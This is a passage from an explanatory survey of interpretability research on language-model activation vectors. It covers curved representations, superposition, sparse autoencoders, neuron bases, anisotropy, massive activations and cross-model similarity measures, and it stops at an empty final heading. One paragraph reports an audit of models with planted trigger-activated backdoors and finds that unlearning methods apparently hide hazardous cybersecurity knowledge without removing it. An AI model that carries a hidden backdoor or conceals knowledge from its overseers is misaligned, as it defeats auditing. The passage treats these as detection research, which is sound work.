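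A linear regression on the hidden state after the first layer predicts this count almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985, so the count is a direction by the measurement version of the hypothesis. But when the researchers averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variation took six dimensions. A regression can succeed on such a curve if the curve rises steadily in some direction, as a spiral staircase does, but it doesn't reveal the rest of the curve's shape.

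The model depends on the whole shape. Removing the six dimensions made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average for the current count with the average for another count, in these six dimensions only, changed whether the model predicted a line break.

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a single direction wouldn't work. The first is that, to keep 150 counts distinguishable on a straight line, the vectors for high counts would have to be extremely long, and normalisation would remove much of the difference in length. On a curve, all the vectors can have similar lengths and still be far enough apart.

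The second reason is that the model has to compare the count with the width of the line. Attention heads compare vectors with dot products. If each quantity were a single number, the dot product would multiply them, and the result would keep growing as the count grew, with no peak where the two are nearly equal. If the quantities lie on curves instead, a head can rotate one curve so that a count of 45, for instance, lines up with a width of 50. The dot product is then largest when about five characters remain. The researchers found several such heads, each with a different offset.

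The geometry becomes simpler again at the end of the computation, where the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word occupy nearly perpendicular parts of the space. A flat boundary can therefore separate the cases where the word fits on the line from those where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports curves similar to Claude's in Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models. The linear regression did less well than in Claude, with a highest R² of 0.79 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.87 in Gemma-2-9B. GPT-2 reached only 0.36, and the GPT-2 models put only 12 to 20% of line breaks in the right place. T-Tech didn't intervene on the vectors, so its results describe the curve's shape but don't show whether the models use it.

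### What "linear" can still mean

The circle and the curve rule out the strong version of the hypothesis, in which every concept is a single direction. Lee and colleagues list other exceptions, including spirals for the numbers in two-digit addition. But much of the linear picture is compatible with these shapes. The weekday circle lies in a plane, and the count curve lies in six dimensions out of thousands. Engels and colleagues propose that a hidden state is a sum of many such low-dimensional parts, most of them absent from any given text. A direction is then the special case of a part with one dimension. (How a vector can hold more parts than it has dimensions is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

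Linear tools still work for some purposes on the circle. A linear probe can pick out Monday, because only Monday scores above 0.8 in the example above, so a successful probe doesn't show that the encoding is one-dimensional. A single matrix can also move every day to the next, because rotation by a seventh of a turn is a linear map. No fixed vector can do this, so "the next day" can be a linear relation without being a direction.

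The weak version, that *some* concepts are directions, is well supported, but Lee and colleagues object that no result could refute it, because any concept found to be curved can be treated as an exception. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) similarly treats the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations count as the same.

Lee and colleagues propose replacing the general hypothesis with specific ones. For each, researchers would specify the model, the place in it, the concept, the set of texts, and how accurate a linear map must be to count. They would also specify whether they claim only that the vector encodes the concept linearly or also that the model uses this encoding. For example, the hypothesis that LLaMA-2 has a male–female direction in its last layer is well supported for the word pairs that Park and colleagues used. That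 evidence gives little reason to expect a single direction for deception in the middle layers of another model.

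## Can one activation vector be split into interpretable parts?

A probe finds the direction of one concept that a researcher has chosen in advance. But a hidden state encodes many concepts at once, and nobody has thought to look for most of them. If the hidden state is roughly a sum of directions, one for each concept in the text, it should be possible to recover all of those directions. The main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large set of directions without labels. In late 2026, several researchers argued that the model's own neurons work better as interpretable parts than the field had assumed.

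### Superposition

A space with *d* dimensions can have at most *d* directions that are all perpendicular to each other. If every concept needed its own perpendicular direction, the largest GPT-2 could encode only 1,600 concepts. The superposition hypothesis is that models encode many more by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular.

The smallest example has three concepts in two dimensions. Their directions are *a* = (1, 0), *b* = (−0.5, 0.87) and *c* = (−0.5, −0.87), each 120 degrees from the other two. The vector for a text is the sum of its concepts' directions, and the dot product of that vector with each direction measures how strongly that concept is present.

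| Concepts in the text | Vector | Dot product with *a* | With *b* | With *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| *a* and *b* | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| *a*, *b* and *c* | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Counting a concept as present when its dot product is positive gives the right answer in the first two rows, but the strengths in the second row are 0.5 instead of the true value of 1. In the third row the directions cancel, so the vector is the same as for a text with none of the three concepts. The arrangement therefore works only if all three rarely occur together.

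*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) states the two usual assumptions, that only a few concepts are active at once and that their directions are nearly perpendicular. The dot product of the activation vector with a concept's direction then approximates that concept's strength. The other active concepts cause an error called interference. If all concepts have strength 1 and every pair of directions has a cosine of 0.05 or −0.05, with random signs, then 20 other active concepts cause a typical error of 0.05 × √20, or about 0.22. With an error that size, it is still easy to tell whether a concept is present. With 400 other active concepts, the error is about 1, as large as the concept's own strength.

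### How many directions fit

The number of directions that fit depends on how much they can overlap without disrupting the model. Guha estimates this limit by taking the average cosine between all pairs of rows in the embedding matrix and adding two standard deviations. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has a width of 4,096, the result is 0.0645.

Random directions don't pack well at that tolerance. Guha's simulations imply that only about 277 of them fit before some pair overlaps too much. Guha then used gradient descent to push vectors apart, and found that the number *k* of directions with a largest cosine of ε roughly follows

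$$k \le d \cdot \exp\left(\frac{d\,\varepsilon^2}{1.293}\right)$$

A version of this formula with more adjustable parameters gives about 40 million directions for Llama 2, whose input embeddings and unembedding rows need roughly 64,000.

The 40 million is a very loose estimate. Guha's experiments used at most 32,000 vectors, so the formulas extrapolate more than a thousandfold. The simpler formula fits the experiments almost as well (an R² of 0.9984, compared with 0.9998) but gives about 2 billion directions for the same model. The estimate is also extremely sensitive to the tolerance. At a width of 8,192, raising the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.09 raises it from 240 million to 200 trillion. Guha therefore recommends using the numbers only to compare models, and says it is still a hypothesis that a tolerance measured on embeddings also applies to hidden states.

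Llama 2's 32,000 tokens far exceed the 277 random directions, but this doesn't support Guha's further conclusion that training packs directions better than chance does. The 277 is the limit if *every* pair must stay below the tolerance, but many pairs of tokens exceed it. Cosines between random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a standard deviation of 1/64, so 32,000 random vectors would have a tolerance of about 0.03 by Guha's definition, less than half of Llama's. The calculation does support the basic premise of superposition, that a space can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, though it doesn't show how many of them a model uses.

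### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to find the directions from the activation vectors alone. It learns a dictionary of vectors $d_1, \dots, d_m$, where *m* is usually much larger than the width of the model, and rewrites each hidden state $h$ as a sum of a few of them. The encoder computes how strongly each entry is active, and the decoder adds up the entries:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i d_i$$

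ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training runs over a very large number of hidden states and adjusts the encoder, the dictionary and the constants to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most activations to zero, and λ sets its strength. The dictionary vectors have a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making them longer and the activations smaller. Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest activations.

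The vectors *a*, *b* and *c* from the example above can serve as both the dictionary and the rows of the encoder, with the constants set to zero. For $h$ = (1.9, 0.2), the dot products are 1.9, −0.78 and −1.12. ReLU changes the negative values to 0, so the reconstruction is 1.9 × *a* = (1.9, 0). The squared error is 0.04. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.19 and the total loss is 0.23.

Mixtures are harder to split. The vector 2*a* + *b* is (1.5, 0.87), and its dot products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The encoder finds too little of *a* and misses *b* completely, because interference from *a* cancels it. Other encoder weights would split this vector correctly, but no single set of weights works for every mixture of two of these concepts.

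The dictionary entries, or dictionary features, start out unlabeled. To label one, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active, and a person or a language model describes what the passages have in common. They can test the description by checking whether another model can use it to predict where the entry will be active in new text. They can also apply the unembedding to the entry's vector to see which tokens it promotes. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) lists the extra work of labeling among the method's drawbacks, along with training that is often unstable.

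### From a one-layer model to Claude

The method became popular after Anthropic (2023) used it to find interpretable dictionary features in a small one-layer transformer. When announcing the work, Anthropic wrote that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science". Other researchers applied the method to Pythia-70M and found a feature that responded to words beginning with "w", according to Lee and colleagues.

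Eight months later, Anthropic (2024) reported that the method also worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and found millions of entries. The best-known one responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers raised its activation, Claude's answers focused more on the bridge. More recently, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) presents a "turn-averaged" version of sparse autoencoders.

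### What the dictionaries leave out

To measure what a sparse autoencoder misses, one can replace the hidden state with the autoencoder's reconstruction while the model runs. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of forum comments, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that doing this at one layer with the best autoencoders of the time usually made a model about as bad at prediction as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Tracing a computation through several layers takes several autoencoders at once, which may make the predictions even worse.

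Papers often hid this problem by reporting the share of the loss that the reconstruction restores, compared with setting the whole activation to zero. Setting it to zero does so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good in comparison. In a reply to Bushnaq, the researcher leogao agreed that this baseline is misleading but proposed also judging autoencoders on how well people can explain when each entry is active. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replied that converting losses to compute is difficult and that nobody really knew how to evaluate an autoencoder. Bushnaq's figures are rough and more than two years old, but the missing part of the vector clearly mattered to those models' predictions.

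The entries also depend on the size of the dictionary, and a larger dictionary can change what the general entries respond to. Suppose a small dictionary has an entry for French, (1, 0), and one for legal text, (0, 1). The vector (3, 4) is then 3 × "French" + 4 × "legal". A larger dictionary might add an entry for French law, (0.6, 0.8), which makes the same vector 5 × "French law". Both sums are exact, but the activations add up to 7 with the first and 5 with the second, so the penalty favours the second. The "French" entry is then inactive on French legal text, and anyone using it to detect French would miss those passages. Researchers call this problem absorption.

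Even when the dictionary size is fixed, the entries an autoencoder learns depend on its random starting weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in those weights. With 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the entries were shared between runs. If the dictionary were a list of the model's own concepts, we would expect most entries to recur in every run.

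The most discouraging evidence about usefulness comes from classification. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on the activations of dictionary entries with ordinary probes on hidden states. The tests covered conditions where a good dictionary should help, such as few examples, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. The dictionary probes sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods gave no consistent improvement. This makes sense if the labels are good enough to find a direction, because a linear probe can use any direction in the hidden state, including those the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

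*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that such comparisons test the wrong use of sparse autoencoders. A probe needs someone to name the concept first, but a sparse autoencoder can find concepts nobody asked about. That seems right, and it fits the automated test on Claude Opus 4.6, in which an AI agent looking for unknown facts about the model did only slightly worse with sparse autoencoders than with the Jacobian lens.

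For discovery, though, researchers need to know that an interpretable entry reflects something the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists sparse autoencoders among the methods that can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. An untrained transformer still receives real text, so its vectors reflect which tokens are present. An entry for words beginning with "w" might therefore appear without any training of the model, whereas an entry for lies would be more surprising. Running the same autoencoder on an untrained copy of the model would show which entries to discount.

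### The model's own neurons

The output vectors of a transformer's MLP neurons already form a dictionary. Each neuron has one fixed output vector, which it multiplies by its activation and adds to the residual stream. A hidden state is therefore the sum of the starting vector, the attention outputs, and one term for every neuron in the layers below. This decomposition requires no extra training and has no reconstruction error.

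Researchers had mostly given up on interpreting individual neurons because a single neuron seemed to respond to unrelated things. In a later summary of its research, Anthropic wrote that each concept is spread across many neurons and that each neuron is involved in many concepts. But *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, which looked for more than 100 concepts in seven models, found that while early layers used combinations of neurons in superposition, middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to higher-level concepts.

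In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, and used neurons to trace which parts of a model cause a given output. This removes one of the main reasons for training a dictionary, which was to get a shorter explanation.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) addresses the older objections with a different way of interpreting neurons. Earlier researchers mostly looked at which texts activate a neuron. Shone and Dunlap also used the Jacobian lens to find which words the neuron's output vector makes the model more likely to produce.

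The first objection is that a single neuron responds to unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's output connects these inputs, because it promotes "John" in both cases. An automated description based on the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention the name. In Llama models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers and can be strongly negative, in which case the neuron adds the reverse of its output vector. This neuron promotes "John" only when its activation is negative.

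In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts *at once* about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning, since a neuron could add different concepts on different occasions. The result also depends on what counts as one concept. The saint and the hacking tool have little in common except their name, so "John" is a single concept only if concepts are words the model might output.

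Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This is evidence against a second objection, that neurons in different layers are not comparable because the encoding changes from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues had found that hidden states in distant layers vary in different ways. Both findings can be true, because the mix of things the hidden states encode may change while the direction for each one stays about the same.

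The last objection is that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. But these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can still follow how the model recalls it.

### Using neurons to detect and steer

Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful in practice in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using their descriptions, the passages that activate them most, and the words the Jacobian lens gives for them. This requires no labelled examples of the behaviour being studied, but someone must first produce the descriptions and the lens.

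The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness, so a trained probe is usually the better detector when labels are available. The neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods for steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden state to change the model's behaviour.

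Neurons have another advantage when a model has been fine-tuned, or trained further for some purpose. Each neuron in the new model has a counterpart in the original, so researchers can compare them one by one, whereas the features of separately trained autoencoders don't match up this way. Shone and Dunlap made these comparisons on models with planted problems, such as backdoors, which are behaviours that only a certain trigger sets off. Comparing the neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap also examined models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

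### How clean are the neurons?

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, Goodfire, October 2026) makes a stronger claim, that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons that seem to mix concepts. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main function, another 7% had two related ones, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, by contrast, raters gave the median neuron in Anthropic's one-layer model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable.

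Cammarata thinks most of the apparent mixing comes from growth during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated. This account is plausible for such cases, but it also makes the 90% figure flexible, because almost any two things can be connected through enough intermediate steps. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on what one counts as "one thing" and on how many weak activations one includes.

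The architecture may also matter. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that single neurons in AlexNet, an early image model, explain its activations worse than principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Cammarata reports that almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, another early image model, were interpretable at first, but 99 to 100% were after ordinary changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data.

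*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), reports more precise tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many small MLP blocks called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on every token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a neuron's description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, so a more convincing test had that model predict the strength of the neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real values with these predictions undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

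inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models and asked how many neurons each one needs to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, because larger models have so many more neurons. The count also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary, non-expert models. Goodfire's own model looks less sparse once one counts the shared expert, which handles every token and which Goodfire had left untouched. It then keeps about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%.

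These results are compatible with the claim that most neurons have one job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. But even if every neuron had one clear job, a list of 286,000 terms would be too long for a person to read, so the neurons would still have to be grouped or ranked before anyone could use them to explain a prediction.

Even if the neurons are clean, the hidden state could still contain superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream but not among the neurons. If it occurred everywhere, interference would make the computation too noisy, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. The stream also needs compression much more than the neurons do. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, 458,752 neurons write to a stream of width 4,096, so their output vectors can't all be perpendicular.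 Neurons could therefore be good units for what the MLP blocks compute, but someone with only the hidden state would still need a dictionary to split it.

### When several decompositions fit

The sum over neurons is exact but very long, while a sparse autoencoder's sum is shorter but approximate. The J-space provides another description, made of a few vectors that each stand for a token. Reconstruction error alone isn't enough to choose between these descriptions, because it is zero for the neurons even if they are uninterpretable, and zero for both dictionaries in the French law example.

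The shortest sum also may not match the parts the model uses. "French law" is shorter than "French" plus "legal", but the model may still use the two separately, for example "French" to determine the language of its answer and "legal" to determine its tone. To find out, one would have to check which directions affect the later layers.

The parts may also not behave like a sum. If they did, adding two directions should produce both of their effects. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained two vectors that each steer a model towards a different task, but whose sum steers it towards an unrelated third one. A single vector could also steer towards a different task at each of four strengths, although a vector's length is supposed to reflect only how strongly a concept is present. Hewitt optimised the vectors to have these effects, and they may never occur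 on ordinary text. Still, they show that knowing what each direction does alone isn't enough to predict what they do together, which is a good reason to test combinations as well as single directions.

A complete and correct list of concepts could still leave out how they relate. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* explains that adding vectors is a good way to represent an unordered set. If a model only added the directions for "Anna", "Ben" and "pay", the result would be the same for "Anna paid Ben" and "Ben paid Anna". To distinguish them, the model must encode something more, such as separate directions for the payer and the recipient, which a dictionary labelled only "Anna" and "Ben" would miss.

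Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and explicit alternatives to test it against. They also ask whether the data could identify a single explanation even in principle. For a dictionary, this would mean training it several times, reporting which entries recur, and comparing them with entries from an untrained model. An entry that passes these tests is a reasonable candidate for something the model has learned. But two dictionaries could both pass and still divide French law into different entries. Either might be good enough for finding French legal texts, but only experiments on the model could show whether it represents "French" and "legal" separately.

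## When do distances and angles between activation vectors mislead?

Many studies compare whole activation vectors. Researchers cluster hidden states to group similar texts, and measure how far a vector moves from one layer to the next or how much fine-tuning changes it. They mostly use the cosine of the angle between two vectors or the Euclidean distance, which is the length of the difference between them. In older word vectors such as GloVe, the cosine roughly matches people's judgements of how similar two words are. But in a transformer's hidden states, a few numbers that have little to do with the text can determine both measures almost completely. This can happen to the cosine even though it seems suited to transformers, where each block rescales its input to a standard size and so responds mainly to the input's direction.

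### Vectors that all point the same way

In the smallest GPT-2, with a width of 768, random directions would typically have cosines within 0.04 of zero. Ethayarajh (2019) found in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* that the average cosine between this model's hidden states for randomly chosen words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Researchers call a set of vectors anisotropic if it favours some directions in this way. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) reports average cosines far above chance in transformers for several kinds of data. Input embeddings can be anisotropic too, with average cosines typically between 0.1 and 0.9 in the group of mostly tied models that Guha identified.

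One large entry that all the vectors share is enough to cause this. In the toy model below, the first entry is always 10, and only the other two depend on the word.

| Word | Vector | Cosine with "dog" | Vector minus the mean | Cosine with "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (10, 2, 1) | 1 | (0, 2, 1) | 1 |
| wolf | (10, 1, 2) | 0.99 | (0, 1, 2) | 0.80 |
| tax | (10, −2, −1) | 0.90 | (0, −2, −1) | −1 |
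| loan | (10, −1, −2) | 0.91 | (0, −1, −2) | −0.80 |

The first entry adds 100 to every dot product, and the other two entries change it by at most 5, so even "dog" and "tax" look alike. The mean of the four vectors is (10, 0, 0). Subtracting it from each vector (mean-centring) removes the shared part and separates the animals from the financial terms.

Ethayarajh corrected the cosines by subtracting the average cosine for random pairs of words in the same layer. If two uses of "dog" have a cosine of 0.95 and random words average 0.99, they are less alike than random words are. With this correction, the last-layer vectors for one word in different sentences were hardly more alike than those for unrelated words.

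The average cosine is also a limited measure of anisotropy, because it depends on where a set of vectors is centred as well as on its shape. *IsoScore* (2021) points out that centring a cloud of points at the origin can take the average from near 1 to near 0 without changing the cloud's shape.

### A few entries that dominate the cosine

A cosine is a sum with one term for each entry, so it is easy to check how much each entry contributes. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia for GPT-2, XLNet and two other transformers of the same width. In the last layers of XLNet, a single entry out of 768 produced about 99% of the average cosine. Its mean value in the final layer was 180, while the other entries averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77.

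A large entry that is the same in every vector pushes all cosines towards 1 but can leave their order mostly intact, as in the table. A large entry that varies between vectors does more harm. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the dominant entry from XLNet's last layer, the new cosines explained 3% of the variance in the old ones. The figure was 23% after removing three entries from GPT-2's last layer, and at least 95% after removing three from the older word vectors.

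Mean-centring can't fix this. Suppose the first entry is 30 for "dog" and "tax" and 10 for "wolf" and "loan", perhaps because of where the words appeared in their sentences. Subtracting the mean changes these values to 10 and −10, and "dog" then has a cosine of 0.90 with "tax" and −0.91 with "wolf". Standardising, which also divides each entry by its standard deviation, changes the cosines to −0.33 with "tax" and 0.20 with "wolf", so "wolf" is again the closer word.

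Timkey and van Schijndel found the same in the real models when they compared them with human ratings of word similarity. Subtracting the mean helped in most models but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, while standardising helped almost everywhere. After standardising, the last layers matched the ratings about as well as the middle layers did, although earlier work had concluded that the last layers represent word meaning poorly.

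The dominant entries respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text. Setting them to zero in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed the predictions. But Xu found that even small movements of the final hidden state can change which token is most likely.

### Massive activations

Some of the largest entries in a model's activation vectors occur at only one or two tokens. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found at most four of them among the roughly 40,000 entries in a layer's activations when LLaMA2-7B processed short sentences. The largest was about 2,600, and the median size was 0.2. They always appeared in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They emerged in layer 2 and hardly changed until layer 30.

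Setting these four massive activations to zero lowered the model's average accuracy on five sets of questions from 69% to 37%, while setting four ordinary numbers to zero had no effect. Replacing the massive activations with their averages over many texts also had no effect, so the model depends on them even though they carry almost no information about the text.

Massive activations are closely linked to attention sinks, the positions that attention heads attend to when nothing else is relevant. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) explain the connection in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. Normalisation divides a vector by its size, so a few huge entries shrink all the others to almost nothing. Different tokens then give nearly the same normalised vector, which a head can easily learn to pick out. In the seven models they tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations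 when placed first in the text. Once these activations appear, the cosine between the vectors of any two of these tokens approaches 1.

Attention sinks don't require massive activations, though. The same researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an extra normalisation step at the end of each block. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, while the rate of attention sinks barely changed (from 46.0% to 44.7%) and the model predicted text slightly better. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) separated the two with another change to the architecture, and suggests that massive activations limit the gradients that reach the sink token during training. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces massive activations to a single entry in the input of one MLP block.

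One very long vector can also distort statistics computed over a whole prompt. Suppose the first token's vector has length 1,000 and the other 99 have length 10. The first vector's squared length is 1,000,000, while the squared lengths of the others add up to 9,900. The first vector's direction therefore accounts for at least 99% of the total squared length, however varied the other 99 vectors are.

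This casts doubt on Skean and colleagues' interpretation of the middle layers. They had found that a prompt's vectors spread over far fewer directions there, and took this to mean that the model discards low-level detail. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found that the spread begins to drop where the first token's vector becomes huge. When they stopped the first MLP block in Llama 3 8B from writing to that token, the entropy that measures the spread stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02. The other tokens' vectors may therefore keep much more detail than the original measurement suggested.

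### Longer vectors in later layers

Hidden states also get longer with depth, so a distance that is large in an early layer may be negligible in a late one. They often grow by several orders of magnitude, according to *LayerRoPE* (2026). Some growth is expected even if each layer adds an independent random vector of length 1, a case considered in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025). The squared lengths add up on average, so after *L* layers the sum has a length of about √*L*. To change this sum as much as the early layers did, a later layer must add a longer vector, which makes the sum grow even faster. In the largest GPT-2, the vectors grow by about 4.5% per layer through most of the network, which makes them about five times as long after 36 layers.

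Length also affects the cosine between a layer's input and its output. If a layer adds a vector of length 10 at a right angle, it turns a hidden state of length 10 by 45 degrees but one of length 100 by only about 6 degrees. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes how this can make late layers ineffective. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the layers' contributions relative to the residual stream drop sharply near the middle and stay small until the last few layers. This is a reason to suspect that those layers do less, but not proof, because a small change may be in a direction that matters.

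The growth also depends on the architecture. The Attention Residuals in Kimi K3, for example, keep the vectors' lengths bounded.

### Partly arbitrary coordinates

Rotating the whole residual stream can leave a model's behaviour unchanged, and it preserves cosines and distances, but stretching some entries more than others changes them. The learned weights in RMSNorm stretch entries this way, and one can move them into the next matrix without changing any output. Suppose two normalised vectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the learned weights are 3 and 1. Applying the weights gives (3, 1) and (3, −1), which raises the cosine from 0 to 0.8. The model's behaviour doesn't determine which value is the true similarity. At the last layer, one can also transform the vectors without changing the output, which led Park and colleagues to propose their causal inner product.

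Standardising doesn't remove the arbitrariness, because it works on each entry separately. Rotating the stream first would change the standardised cosines, even though the model would be functionally the same.

### Comparing whole layers and models

Two separately trained models may have different widths, and their entries don't correspond even if the widths are equal. Researchers therefore compare the relations *among* vectors. They run both models on the same texts and check whether texts that are similar in one are also similar in the other. The most common measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019. In its linear form, one subtracts each model's mean vector and makes a table of dot products between all pairs of texts, *K* for one model and *L* for the other. CKA is the cosine between the two tables:

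$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

Suppose model A has a width of one and represents three texts as 1, 0 and −1, while model B represents them as (0, 2), (0, 0) and (0, −2). Every dot product between texts in B is four times the corresponding one in A, so the CKA is 1. A third model that represents the texts as 1, −1 and 0 has a CKA of 0.25 with A. CKA ignores rotations and overall scale, but high-variance directions dominate it, as they dominate the cosine.

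CKA can also be high for unrelated vectors, because the sum above includes each text's dot product with itself, which is always positive and is large in wide models. For independent random vectors of width *d* and *n* texts, CKA is about *d*/(*d* + *n*). With a width of 4,096 and 1,024 texts, that is 0.8. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that this inflates scores too, because deeper models provide more chances for a high one.

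To correct for this, they shuffle the texts of one model, so that any real correspondence disappears, and repeat the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. They count only the part of the original score above the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores as similarity.

### Do models converge on the same representation?

These measurement problems affect one of the best-known claims about activation vectors. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that as models improve, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from text and others from images. They reason that all this data comes from the same world, and that the more tasks a model has to solve, the fewer representations suit all of them.

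"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" bases its main evidence on nearest neighbours. It took captioned images from Wikipedia, found each image's nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model, and calculated the share of neighbours the two lists had in common. Better language models matched vision models more closely. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more similar to each other. The highest score between a language model and a vision model was 0.16 out of 1. With 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours each, chance would give about 0.01, so the agreement is well above chance, but most of the neighbours still differ.

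Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on 204 pairs of models with their shuffling method. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are close together but not on the distances between them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction for searching over layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, so convergence in the overall geometry remains an open question.

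The evidence from neighbours has also weakened. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) used a million image–caption pairs instead of about a thousand, and found a much weaker tendency for better language models to match vision models more closely. This is probably because an image's nearest neighbours in a small set share only its broad subject, whereas matching in a large set depends on finer distinctions. However, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that the trend continues in newer models if the captions are clean and informative. Even so, language and vision models remain much less similar to each other than models of the same kind are.

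*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) computed the Jacobian lens's word vectors in language and vision models and found that a single rotation, fitted on some of the words, mostly aligns the vectors across models. When a word's vector from a text-only model was rotated into a model that describes images and added to one region of an image, the second model reported a different object in that region. This shows that the two models use compatible directions, which neighbour overlap cannot show. However, models that describe images usually contain a language model, so this experiment may partly compare text with text. Overall, the evidence supports partial agreement between models better than convergence on a single representation.

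### Checking a comparison

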